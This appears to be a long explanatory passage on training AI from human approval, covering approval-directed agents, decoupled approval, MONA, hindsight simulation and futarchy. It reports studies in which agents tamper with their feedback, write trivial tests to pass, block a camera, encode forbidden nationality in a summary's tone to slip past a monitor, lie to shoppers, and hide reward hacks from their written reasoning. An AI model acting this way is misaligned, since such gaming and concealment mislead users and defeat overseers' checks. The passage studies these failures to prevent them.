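Suppose action judgments have an s of 1 and end-state judgments an s of 2. If the AI searches 1,000 actions but only 10 end states, it will overrate its chosen action by 3.24 and its chosen end state by 3.08. This difference in search is plausible because an AI can easily write a thousand proposals, while someone has to carry out or simulate each action to show its result. The difference in search shrinks if a reward model rates descriptions of both actions and end states.

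A survey would make the action judgments look much more reliable than the end-state judgments, even though the wider search removes their advantage. If the true values in the survey have a variance of 4 and the errors change each time, test-retest reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 for the action judgments and 4/(4 + 4) = 0.50 for the end-state judgments.

Overrating does no harm when the AI is choosing among equally good options, but it matters when the judge compares the best-rated option with something outside the search, such as doing nothing. If all 1,000 proposals are 2 points worse than doing nothing, the best-rated one will still look about 1.2 points better.

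When the options differ in quality, searching also finds better ones. If their true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation t, the winner is on average better than a typical option by

mₙ × t² / √(t² + s²)

and overrated by

mₙ × s² / √(t² + s²).

With t = 2, the best-rated of 1,000 actions is worth 5.8 points more than a typical action and is overrated by 1.4 points. The best-rated of 10 end states is worth 2.2 points more than a typical end state and is overrated by 2.2 points. In this case, searching the 1,000 actions is clearly better, despite the overrating.

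These figures also depend on assumptions about errors. If all the options share part of the error, that part does not affect which one wins. When three quarters of the error variance is shared, the overrating caused by selection falls by half. If errors change from one occasion to the next, a developer can ask for a second rating of the winner, which will be right on average. But a second rating will repeat a stable error, such as a habit of overrating confident answers.

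Rare large errors make wide searches more dangerous than they would be if errors were normally distributed. Suppose the judge overrates 1 option in 500 by 20 points. A search of 10 options has a 2 percent chance of including such an option, while a search of 1,000 has an 86 percent chance.

Picking the highest-rated response makes a fault more common only if the ratings favour that fault. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to get an AI to take over a user's judgment. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Picking from more responses did not substantially raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgment, whereas picking by users' thumbs-up ratings might have raised it.

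## Training AI on approval of its actions

Developers who train an AI agent on people's judgments can let the agent act and then reward it for the results, or they can use foresight feedback, in which an evaluator rates each action before seeing what it leads to. Some researchers have argued that very capable agents should learn mainly from foresight feedback, even though people often forecast badly.

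### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

An evaluator should rate one action above another if they expect it to have better consequences. Consequences therefore still count, but only as the evaluator predicts them. In the earlier notation, the agent maximises J(a), which includes any value d(a) that the evaluator gives to the act itself.

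Christiano thought approval would be easier to define than a goal. An agent that pursues good outcomes needs a measure of how good every outcome is. If its effects are wide enough, its evaluator must be able to judge the whole future. An approval-directed agent needs only a rating of the actions open to it now. Developers can start with simple agents and unaided evaluators, then improve both together.

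He also expected approval-directed agents to cope better with mistakes. If a bored evaluator rates actions carelessly, the agent will do careless work, and someone will probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would change the goal if they found it. An approval-directed agent would accept the change as long as the evaluator approved of it.

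Rating actions before they are taken gives some protection against manipulation. An evaluator would rate a plan to brainwash them very low beforehand, even though they would rate it highly once brainwashed. An agent that goes by the earlier rating therefore has no reason to carry out the plan. It could still gain by describing a bad action attractively, and if it searches through enough descriptions, it may find one that persuades the evaluator.

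Evaluators' ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The agent thinks the evaluator knows whether the bridge will hold. If the evaluator gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose the evaluator instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to the detour, which wastes a little time. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

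The proposal's main weakness is that an approval-directed agent cannot act more wisely than its evaluator. In chess, it would play the moves that the evaluator thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano's answer was to let evaluators use other AI systems as assistants and spend days on a decision that the agent makes in seconds.

Giving raters extra help improves their ratings of actions only if it improves their forecasts of what those actions will lead to. Experts' ratings of proposed AI research, for example, hardly predicted which ideas would work. An approval-directed research agent would have used those ratings to choose its projects.

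### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano argued that an agent with only a vague understanding of people would still know that they don't approve of being killed. A roughly correct model of approval would therefore lead to acceptable behaviour, such as asking the evaluator what to do, and people could correct the remaining errors over time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, thought this was too optimistic. As Christiano summarised the objection, a program that learns to predict approval may model people as approving of whatever maximises some quantity. If it gets that quantity slightly wrong, it may predict approval for an action that kills its users.

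Christiano replied that this would obviously be a bad prediction. He thought the disagreement was about how hard it would be for a machine to notice that. People find the prediction absurd, but perhaps only because they are good at predicting other people.

Ryan Carey suggested in the discussion that the answer depends on which actions the agent considers. A rough model may predict approval well for ordinary human actions. But an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval may choose a strange one that the model badly overrates. The same problem arises in choosing the best-rated of many options, because a wider search is more likely to include a large error.

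Carey's point suggests that Christiano's argument works best for an agent that chooses among a few familiar actions. An agent that invents thousands of new ones needs a much more accurate model of approval. It could also consult the evaluator when it is unsure, and the evaluator would presumably approve of that. But the agent can do this only if it can tell when its predictions are unreliable.

### When the agent can change its own ratings

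Even if the evaluator's ratings are accurate, an agent may be able to interfere with them before they reach the training program. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to remove the incentive to do this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one and learns only from the rating of the other.

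Suppose gathering apples deserves a rating of 5 and tampering with the ratings deserves 1, but tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. If the agent is rated on the action it performs, tampering scores 11 and gathering scores 5. If the rated action is instead chosen independently of the performed one, and the agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to the rating of either action. Gathering then averages 10 and tampering 6, so the agent learns to gather apples.

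The researchers tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could tamper with it by pushing or carrying the blocks. Ordinary training led to tampering in 78 percent of episodes. Agents trained on plain approval, meaning approval of the action they had just performed, tampered in 18 percent, and agents trained on decoupled approval did so in 6 percent. An agent whose rewards did not depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so the tampering under decoupled approval was probably accidental. With a different learning algorithm, the rates were 26 percent for plain approval and 12 percent for decoupled approval.

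Plain approval accounted for most of the improvement. Those agents had no reason to look for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across blocks on the way to the apples.

Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering directly. They trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped detection. This agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

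The experiment does not show how well decoupled approval would work with human evaluators, because the ratings came from a program that had learned the task from the true rewards. The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally, which would not be true if an agent persuaded its evaluator that one particular bad action was good.

### How MONA works

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used approval to train language models that work in several steps. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by combining steps that would not have earned it separately. For instance, an agent might weaken a test in one step and pass it in the next.

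In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward. Because later rewards count, training can teach the agent to prepare for them in ways that nobody understands. MONA leaves them out and maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The training optimizes each action without counting later rewards, so any planning ahead that the agent learns has to come from the evaluator.

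Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can write thorough tests, which are hard to pass, or trivial ones. The table uses made-up scores and treats the evaluator's approval as the whole reward for the tests.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
| Later reward for passing them | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Ordinary training | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 | Trivial |
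| MONA | 0.8 | 0.7 | Thorough |
| MONA, if the evaluator overrates the trivial tests | 0.8 | 0.85 | Trivial |

Under ordinary training, the agent learns to write trivial tests because they gain 0.5 in later reward and lose only 0.1 in approval. MONA still rewards the agent for passing the tests when it writes the program, but that reward no longer affects how it learns to write tests. The agent therefore learns to avoid trivial tests as long as the evaluator rates them slightly lower than good ones, even if the evaluator doesn't realise they are a trick. But if the evaluator is fooled into rating them 0.85, the agent learns to write them under MONA too.

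Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making a bad action look promising.

They also show that MONA need not limit an agent to copying its evaluator. Suppose an expert can correctly say how much reward they would earn after each possible action, but does not always choose the best one. An agent trained on those estimates will do at least as well as the expert. If the estimates instead assume the best possible behaviour after each action, the agent will behave optimally. Both results depend on accurate forecasts, which people often cannot give.

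### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google language model. The model trained on 649 short programming problems. For each one, it wrote ten tests and then a program. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The model also earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed.

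One problem asks for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles could be correct, but a program that always answers "True" would pass them all.

Ordinary training taught the model to write tests like these. The model passed them easily but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. The researchers ran each method ten times. Under both methods, the model tried writing such tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

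The ratings were the same under both methods, so the improvement did not come from a better evaluator. The evaluator could not have preferred thorough tests for their coverage, because its instructions did not mention coverage. If two sets of tests earn equal approval, MONA does not train the model to switch from one to the other. The model may have kept writing varied tests mainly because it had done so before training.

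The approval also had little weight, because the researchers multiplied the reward for the tests by 0.1 before combining it with the reward for the program. With that weighting, the scores in the table would become 0.58 for thorough tests and 1.07 for trivial ones, so ordinary training would favor the trick even more. Developers could give approval more weight, but they would have to know how much reward the best trick could earn.

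The experiment has two limitations. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they acknowledge may have changed how it learned. The evaluator was a language model applying a fixed checklist, so the experiment did not test the effect of approval fatigue.

### Noisy approval and the 2026 reproduction

The researchers studied inaccurate approval in a simpler setting, a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But it can block the camera with one box, push in the other and then push in the first. The agent would earn about 0.95 points if the intended solution took 5 steps, and about 1.8 if the trick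 took 20.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a program that solved the task as intended, then added random errors. When the approval had no errors, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in a single box, while an agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera. Larger errors made the one-step agent less likely to complete the task. Letting it look a few steps further ahead restored its performance, and the researchers still found a horizon at which it did not block the camera.

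A developer can therefore make up for poor approval by letting the agent plan further ahead. But the developer has to stop before the agent can plan to block the camera, and outside a toy grid nobody will know how many steps that takes. Very noisy approval was also less safe than none, since agents without approval blocked the camera less often.

The grid experiment tested only random errors, but people's errors tend to follow patterns. If evaluators consistently overrate long or confident answers, for example, the agent can learn to produce them.

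In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the result and tried a more realistic source of approval. Heath trained two simple programs on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to estimate the chance that an action belonged to the intended solution and the other to estimate the chance that it belonged to the trick. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Used the trick | Completed the task as intended |
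|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data the original team released. They confirm the published contrast, but Heath did not retrain those agents. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment that calculates the agent's best behaviour directly.

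The learned approval prevented the trick, but the agent seldom completed the task. Its best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might have learned to do the task, to use the trick, or to do neither. Most settings were also tried only once.

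### Where the approval comes from

MONA protects against multi-step tricks only if the approval does not depend on what the agent's actions actually lead to. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce this approval, and they expect methods that rely more on results to be less safe.

The most cautious evaluator asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they could not carry out. A less strict evaluator asks how useful the action looks if the agent continues the work. Farquhar and colleagues think the less strict standard will often be the best choice, because people can usually judge a plan more easily than make one.

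An evaluator could also pay a research team or set up a prediction market to forecast how well the action will turn out. But better forecasters can make the training less safe. Suppose an agent hides a clue that will help it earn a high score later, and traders notice. If the market pays out on the score, they will correctly predict a high one, and the evaluator will approve of the action without knowing about the clue. The forecast needs to be about what people want, which is much harder to settle in a market.

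The evaluator could instead watch a simulation of the results before giving approval. If the simulator is perfect, this gives the model much the same incentives as ordinary training. In an experiment with loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information without a monitor detecting it, and MONA prevented this only when the approval did not come from simulated results. Other researchers favour hindsight feedback because people who see results can catch errors they would have missed in advance.

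### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users either, because a flattering answer is a single step that earns immediate approval.

How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. An agent allowed to write and run a whole program before anyone rates its work can fit an elaborate trick into one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that evaluators can judge accurately. For very capable agents, that step may be quite small, so people would have to approve a great many steps or leave the job to a model of their approval.

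The other drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that people cannot recognise in advance. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo its famous move, for example. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that wins is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, an incomprehensible move may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and evaluators may be unable to tell which.

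Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage the tricks do. Suppose that 9 in 10 of the surprising strategies an agent finds are real improvements worth 10 points each, and the rest are tricks that each do 50 points of damage. Learning them all would gain an average of 4 points per strategy, so MONA would do harm by blocking them. If each trick did 200 points of damage, learning them all would lose an average of 11 points per strategy, and it would be better to learn none of them.

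Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for much more capable agents than those of early 2025, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks they thought developers could usually detect and correct. They also warned that it removes only one incentive for multi-step tricks. A model might still use one because of something it learned in other training, or discover one by accident.

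### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Developers can also rate each step of the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In 2022 Uesato and other researchers used maths word problems to compare this with rewarding only the final answer. The two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on the steps helped reduce faulty reasoning. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and found that a reward model trained on people's ratings of steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

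Rewarding each step separately does not by itself make training short-sighted. If the rewards for later steps still affect earlier ones, a model can learn steps that each look good but together set up a trick. Ordinary training in the test-writing experiment had this fault because it rewarded the tests and the program separately but then added the rewards together.

Researchers have also found ways to score steps without asking people. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several of these methods, published in 2024, because those methods score a step by the results that follow it. A step-level reward may therefore reflect a person's judgment of the action or, less obviously, a judgment of its results.

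In 2026 researchers still use step-level rewards as one way to supervise models, but developers also read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating. Penalising a model for what it writes there can make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues describe how this might happen with an agent trained to make money online. Suppose it begins to e-mail malicious code and a scanner detects it. If the developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

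Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a real example. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking also covered the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

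If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was behaving much better.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept using such words about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the comparison covers only two small runs.

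An evaluator who rewards a model's written reasoning is judging the model's account of what it did, which the model can change without changing its behaviour. MONA would not solve this if the reasoning and the answer counted as a single step. It would be safer to penalise the hack itself, such as an edit to a test file, and to leave the written reasoning out of the reward.

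## Training AI on judgments of shown results

MONA relies on the evaluator's forecast and keeps results out of training. Other researchers instead want a market or a computer model to predict an action's result, and people to judge only how good that result is. Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs applies the same idea to governments.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

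*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) proposes a system called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, such as a version of GDP that also counts health and leisure. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A proposal would become law whenever the markets clearly predicted that it would raise the measure. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the way it combines information.

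The case for futarchy rests on three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they make poor use of information that somebody has, speculative markets are the best way we know to gather such information, and people can tell afterwards whether a country is rich and happy or poor and miserable. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that markets gather information well because people who know they are ignorant stay out, and those who overrate their knowledge lose money until they leave.

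The markets would use conditional bets. Suppose Virginia Beach's council defines a welfare index W that runs from 0 to 1, and promises to publish its value in thirty years. One market trades an asset that will pay $W, but cancels every trade if the city does not build the storm barrier. Another trades the same asset and cancels every trade if the city does build it. If the prices are 62 cents and 58 cents, traders expect the barrier to raise the index:

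E[W | barrier] − E[W | no barrier] = 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04

Someone who thinks the gates will fail can sell at 62 cents. They gain 12 cents if the city builds the barrier and the index turns out to be 0.50, and they neither gain nor lose if the city never builds it.

In the earlier notation, the markets supply the forecast q and the voters supply the value u. The measure can still include the value of the act itself, d(a), because *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* allows it to count some actions as good or bad in themselves. The council could, for example, subtract points for every family it forces out of its home. A formula can also avoid scope insensitivity, since an index that counts dry buildings gives 60,000 of them ten times the weight of 6,000.

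The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. If a council includes income in its index because it thinks income makes people happy, an index meant to hold only values now also holds a belief. No market will correct that belief, because traders earn money by predicting the index, whatever it contains.

Part of Hanson's evidence for markets is that they beat major opinion polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting US presidential elections. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls this comparison a little misleading because polls measure current opinion and don't forecast results. Comparing markets with poll-based forecasts would be fairer. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8, but a market no better than the company's forecasters would do at least that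 well by chance about 14 percent of the time.

Another objection is that a rich company could buy the policy it wants by pushing up a price. Hanson replies that other traders would profit by betting against the company, so on average manipulators only add noise, and their losses attract better-informed traders. He cites supporting laboratory experiments. His reply depends on enough people with money and knowledge watching the market, which is more likely for a national tax than for one city's floodgates.

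The measure may be a greater weakness. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and so made a few enormous ones. He suggests that several agencies calculate the measure separately and that the government use the median. This guards against false figures, but a policy can also raise the true figure in a way nobody wanted, which is the government's version of reward hacking. For such cases he proposes a veto based on another market, where traders bet on how a proposal will score under the definition of welfare in force a year later. If traders expect representatives to notice a flaw and correct it by then, they can stop the proposal. The veto would miss flaws that take longer than a year to notice.

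Conditional prices can also mislead because a decision reveals information. Suppose traders know that the council will build the barrier only if a secret survey finds a high risk of flooding. If the risk is high, the index will be 0.50 with the barrier and 0.40 without it. If the risk is low, the index will be 0.60 without the barrier. The price will be 50 cents if the council builds and 60 cents if it doesn't, so the barrier will look harmful even though the council would build it only when it would help. This error disappears if the council publishes the survey before trading starts and lets the prices determine its decision.

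### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, applied a similar division of labour to AI training. In its main example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for help choosing a television. The customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat depends on what they expect of the television, and the chatbot can change that expectation.

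Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value the chat. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σₛ b(s|z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K resolution, and z is the customer's state of mind after the chat. U(s, z) is how well things go in state s for a customer who acts on what they now think. The two values differ only in the probabilities they use. One uses the customer's belief, b(s|z), which depends on what the chatbot told them. The other uses P(s), which comes from a world model, a program that predicts what will happen. Developers can withhold the chat from the world model.

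The researchers give the customer a score of −1 if the item they buy fails their requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest item that meets the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays $1,000 when an $800 item would have met the requirement scores 800/1,000 = 0.8.

In one test case, the customer wanted 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose the customer is 90 percent sure that one of those two has 8K, thinks it is the cheapest that does, and buys it. The purchase has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but a hindsight value of −1. The honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0 in both foresight and hindsight. Training on foresight value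 therefore rewards the false claim over the honest answer, and the reward increases with the customer's confidence in the claim.

The chatbots were small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. To train them, the researchers used a larger Llama model in place of people. It played the customer, decided what to buy and said which of two shops had given better service. In hindsight training, it also saw a simulated result of the purchase before judging the service. The table shows Llama 2's scores after training, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

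| Training | Simulated customers' satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with results from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with results from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training helped even when the weaker model simulated the results. Liang and colleagues explain that a world model's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot says, so training does not reward the chatbot for distorting the facts. Training could still reward it for steering customers towards products whose results the world model overestimates. If the simulation wrongly predicted that cheap laptops last ten years, for example, the chatbot would learn to recommend cheap laptops.

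### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots in 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 10 used one trained with hindsight. The researchers told participants what requirement the item had to meet. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

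| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the results. Once they knew, they lowered their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings by more than a point and barely changed their ratings of the other. A developer who saw only the early ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers much better.

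This is good evidence that people can fail to notice a misleading answer until they see what it leads to. It is much weaker evidence about how well people value results, because the researchers had told participants what to want. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and participants learned which within minutes. But someone who changes careers on a chatbot's advice may need years to find out whether the advice was good, and may still be unsure. If a developer simulates those years, the evaluator has to imagine living through them, which brings back errors such as the impact bias.

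Also, all the feedback used to train the chatbots came from the Llama model rather than the participants. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, but a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still get this result about 6 percent of the time.

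Hindsight ratings can be unfair if they reflect luck, a problem known as outcome bias. This matters little in the shop, because the chatbot had information on most of the features and a bad purchase often resulted from its bad advice. It would matter more for medical advice, where a sensible treatment sometimes fails.

### Results that the evaluator never sees

A customer who learns how their own purchase turned out still doesn't know what else they could have bought. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the simulated result would have looked fine. The purchase scored only 770/950 = 0.81. Showing the customer the full details of every model would reveal that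 the cheaper one also had adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues call this oracle hindsight, and it is harder to provide outside a simulated shop.

Results can also arrive after the evaluator stops looking. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort a comparison. If the evaluator sees the first N steps after the advice, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the results they miss can change the difference between two options by at most

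γᴺ⁺¹ × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a perfect future is worth 100. An evaluator who sees 50 days could be wrong by up to 60 points, and one who sees 500 days by at most 0.65. The guarantee is therefore strong for a television but weak for a storm barrier, unless someone can simulate the barrier's effects decades ahead.

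### How shown results can bring tricks back

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for a different reason. They agree that it can help with single-step faults such as flattery, but they expect it to reward tricks that take several steps, as in their experiment with loan applications.

In that experiment, a language model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

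Ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions, which should have been impossible without information about the applicants' nationality, which was forbidden. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed. It had learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 said that she had a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. MONA training avoided this, and its decisions were right about 70 percent of the time.

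Farquhar and colleagues then tried MONA with a different source of approval. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval instead of a model's rating of the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because a favourable tone led the frozen copy to accept the right people.

MONA normally works by giving a step no credit for what happens later. The simulation removed this protection by making the later decision part of the summary's immediate reward. Using a frozen copy did not help, because the model could influence the copy as easily as itself.

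No person judged the results in this experiment. The reward counted accurate decisions, which the researchers had tied to nationality. Someone who saw the English and Welsh summaries side by side might have objected. But an evaluator who saw only one summary and a loan repaid on time would probably have approved of both, since neither shows any sign of the trick.

Showing the result therefore removes the chatbot's advantage, which comes from exploiting the customer's forecast. But it rewards the loan model, because the result looks good even though the way of reaching it is bad.

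| Behaviour | Rated before results | Rated after results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents a feature of a television | Rewarded if the customer believes it | Penalised when the customer finds out |
| Model hides nationality in the tone of a summary | Not rewarded if the evaluator sees no benefit in the tone | Rewarded because the decisions are accurate |

Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight feedback and would leave single-step deception to other methods. Those methods would have to work well, since participants in the shopping study could not tell the misleading chatbot from the better one. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight training to improve as world models do. Farquhar and colleagues' argument implies that it would instead get worse with respect to multi-step tricks, because a more accurate simulation contains more of the real world's opportunities to cheat, which the AI could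 then learn to exploit.

### Can a prediction market supply the forecast?

The MONA researchers have given different answers to this question. Their paper allows approval to come from prediction markets, forecasting tournaments or entire research projects, as long as it does not use the actual outcome of the agent's action, and Farquhar and colleagues repeated this when they announced the paper. A reader objected that traders might correctly guess, without understanding why, that a plan will lead to whatever counts as a good outcome. One of the researchers agreed that individual people can no longer be said to understand the agent's strategy when a market is used, and pointed out that the paper discusses this problem.

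About three months later, members of the team took a stricter position and ruled out using a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict the future and then asking a person whether they like the predicted outcome. They said this method would restore the incentive for multi-step tricks.

In the loan task, for example, a market that forecasts accuracy would predict about 0.70 for a clean summary and about 1.00 for one with nationality coded into its tone, so an evaluator who follows the forecast will approve the coded one. If the market is accurate, rating its forecasts gives the AI the same incentive on average as rating the results. A rule that bans rating actual outcomes but allows rating accurate forecasts of them therefore gives little protection.

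The two statements are compatible if the market only gives advice. An evaluator could ask it how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt, then decide whether a plan to switch suppliers makes sense. The evaluator would still have to understand why the plan should work. Futarchy doesn't require this, so it is close to the arrangement the later statement rules out. It may be less dangerous for governments than for an AI that searches through thousands of actions, because in government people propose a limited number of policies and opponents have time to study them.

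Hanson's veto suggests a possible fix, in which a developer has traders bet on whether evaluators will still approve of an action a year later, after investigating how it worked. Traders who noticed the coded summaries would have a reason to bet against approval if they expected the investigators to find the code. The developer would have to pay for enough investigations to make finding it likely.

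### Judging an action after seeing what followed

An evaluator can also see the results of an action and still be asked to judge the action. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* in November 2026, using six AI models that answer questions with a choice or a score. The models judged an agent's actions in a simulated house, where the agent typed commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet.

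The researchers asked judges whether each of 2,849 actions in 167 completed tasks had made a useful contribution. They first showed the judge only the record up to that action, then gradually added what followed. For one model, JEV, seeing the immediate result moved each action an average of 1.95 places in the ranking of actions within its task. Seeing the whole record moved each action an average of 3.30 places from its original position. That is a large change, since a typical task had about 17 actions, and shuffling 17 actions at random would move each by about 5.6 places.

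In one task, the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back in the cabinet. The table shows JEV's scores, from 0 to 1, for two of these actions.

| What JEV saw | Putting the cold mug in the cabinet | Opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Record up to the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Immediate result as well | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Whole record | 0.60 | 0.76 |

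Before it was shown what followed, JEV ranked the useless action above the necessary one. Showing it the immediate result made this error worse, because the useless action had put the mug in the cabinet, while the necessary one had just opened the microwave. Only later events showed why the microwave had to be opened.

A change in ranking need not be an improvement, so Liu and colleagues also used JEV's scores to train a small language model. For each action, they combined the score with the ordinary reward for completing the task:

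training signal = signal from the result + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score)

The researchers varied what JEV saw and what they asked it. The table shows how often the trained model succeeded in the simulated house and in a simulated online shop.

| What JEV saw | Question | House | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, results only | None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Record up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
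| Record up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole record | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole record | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

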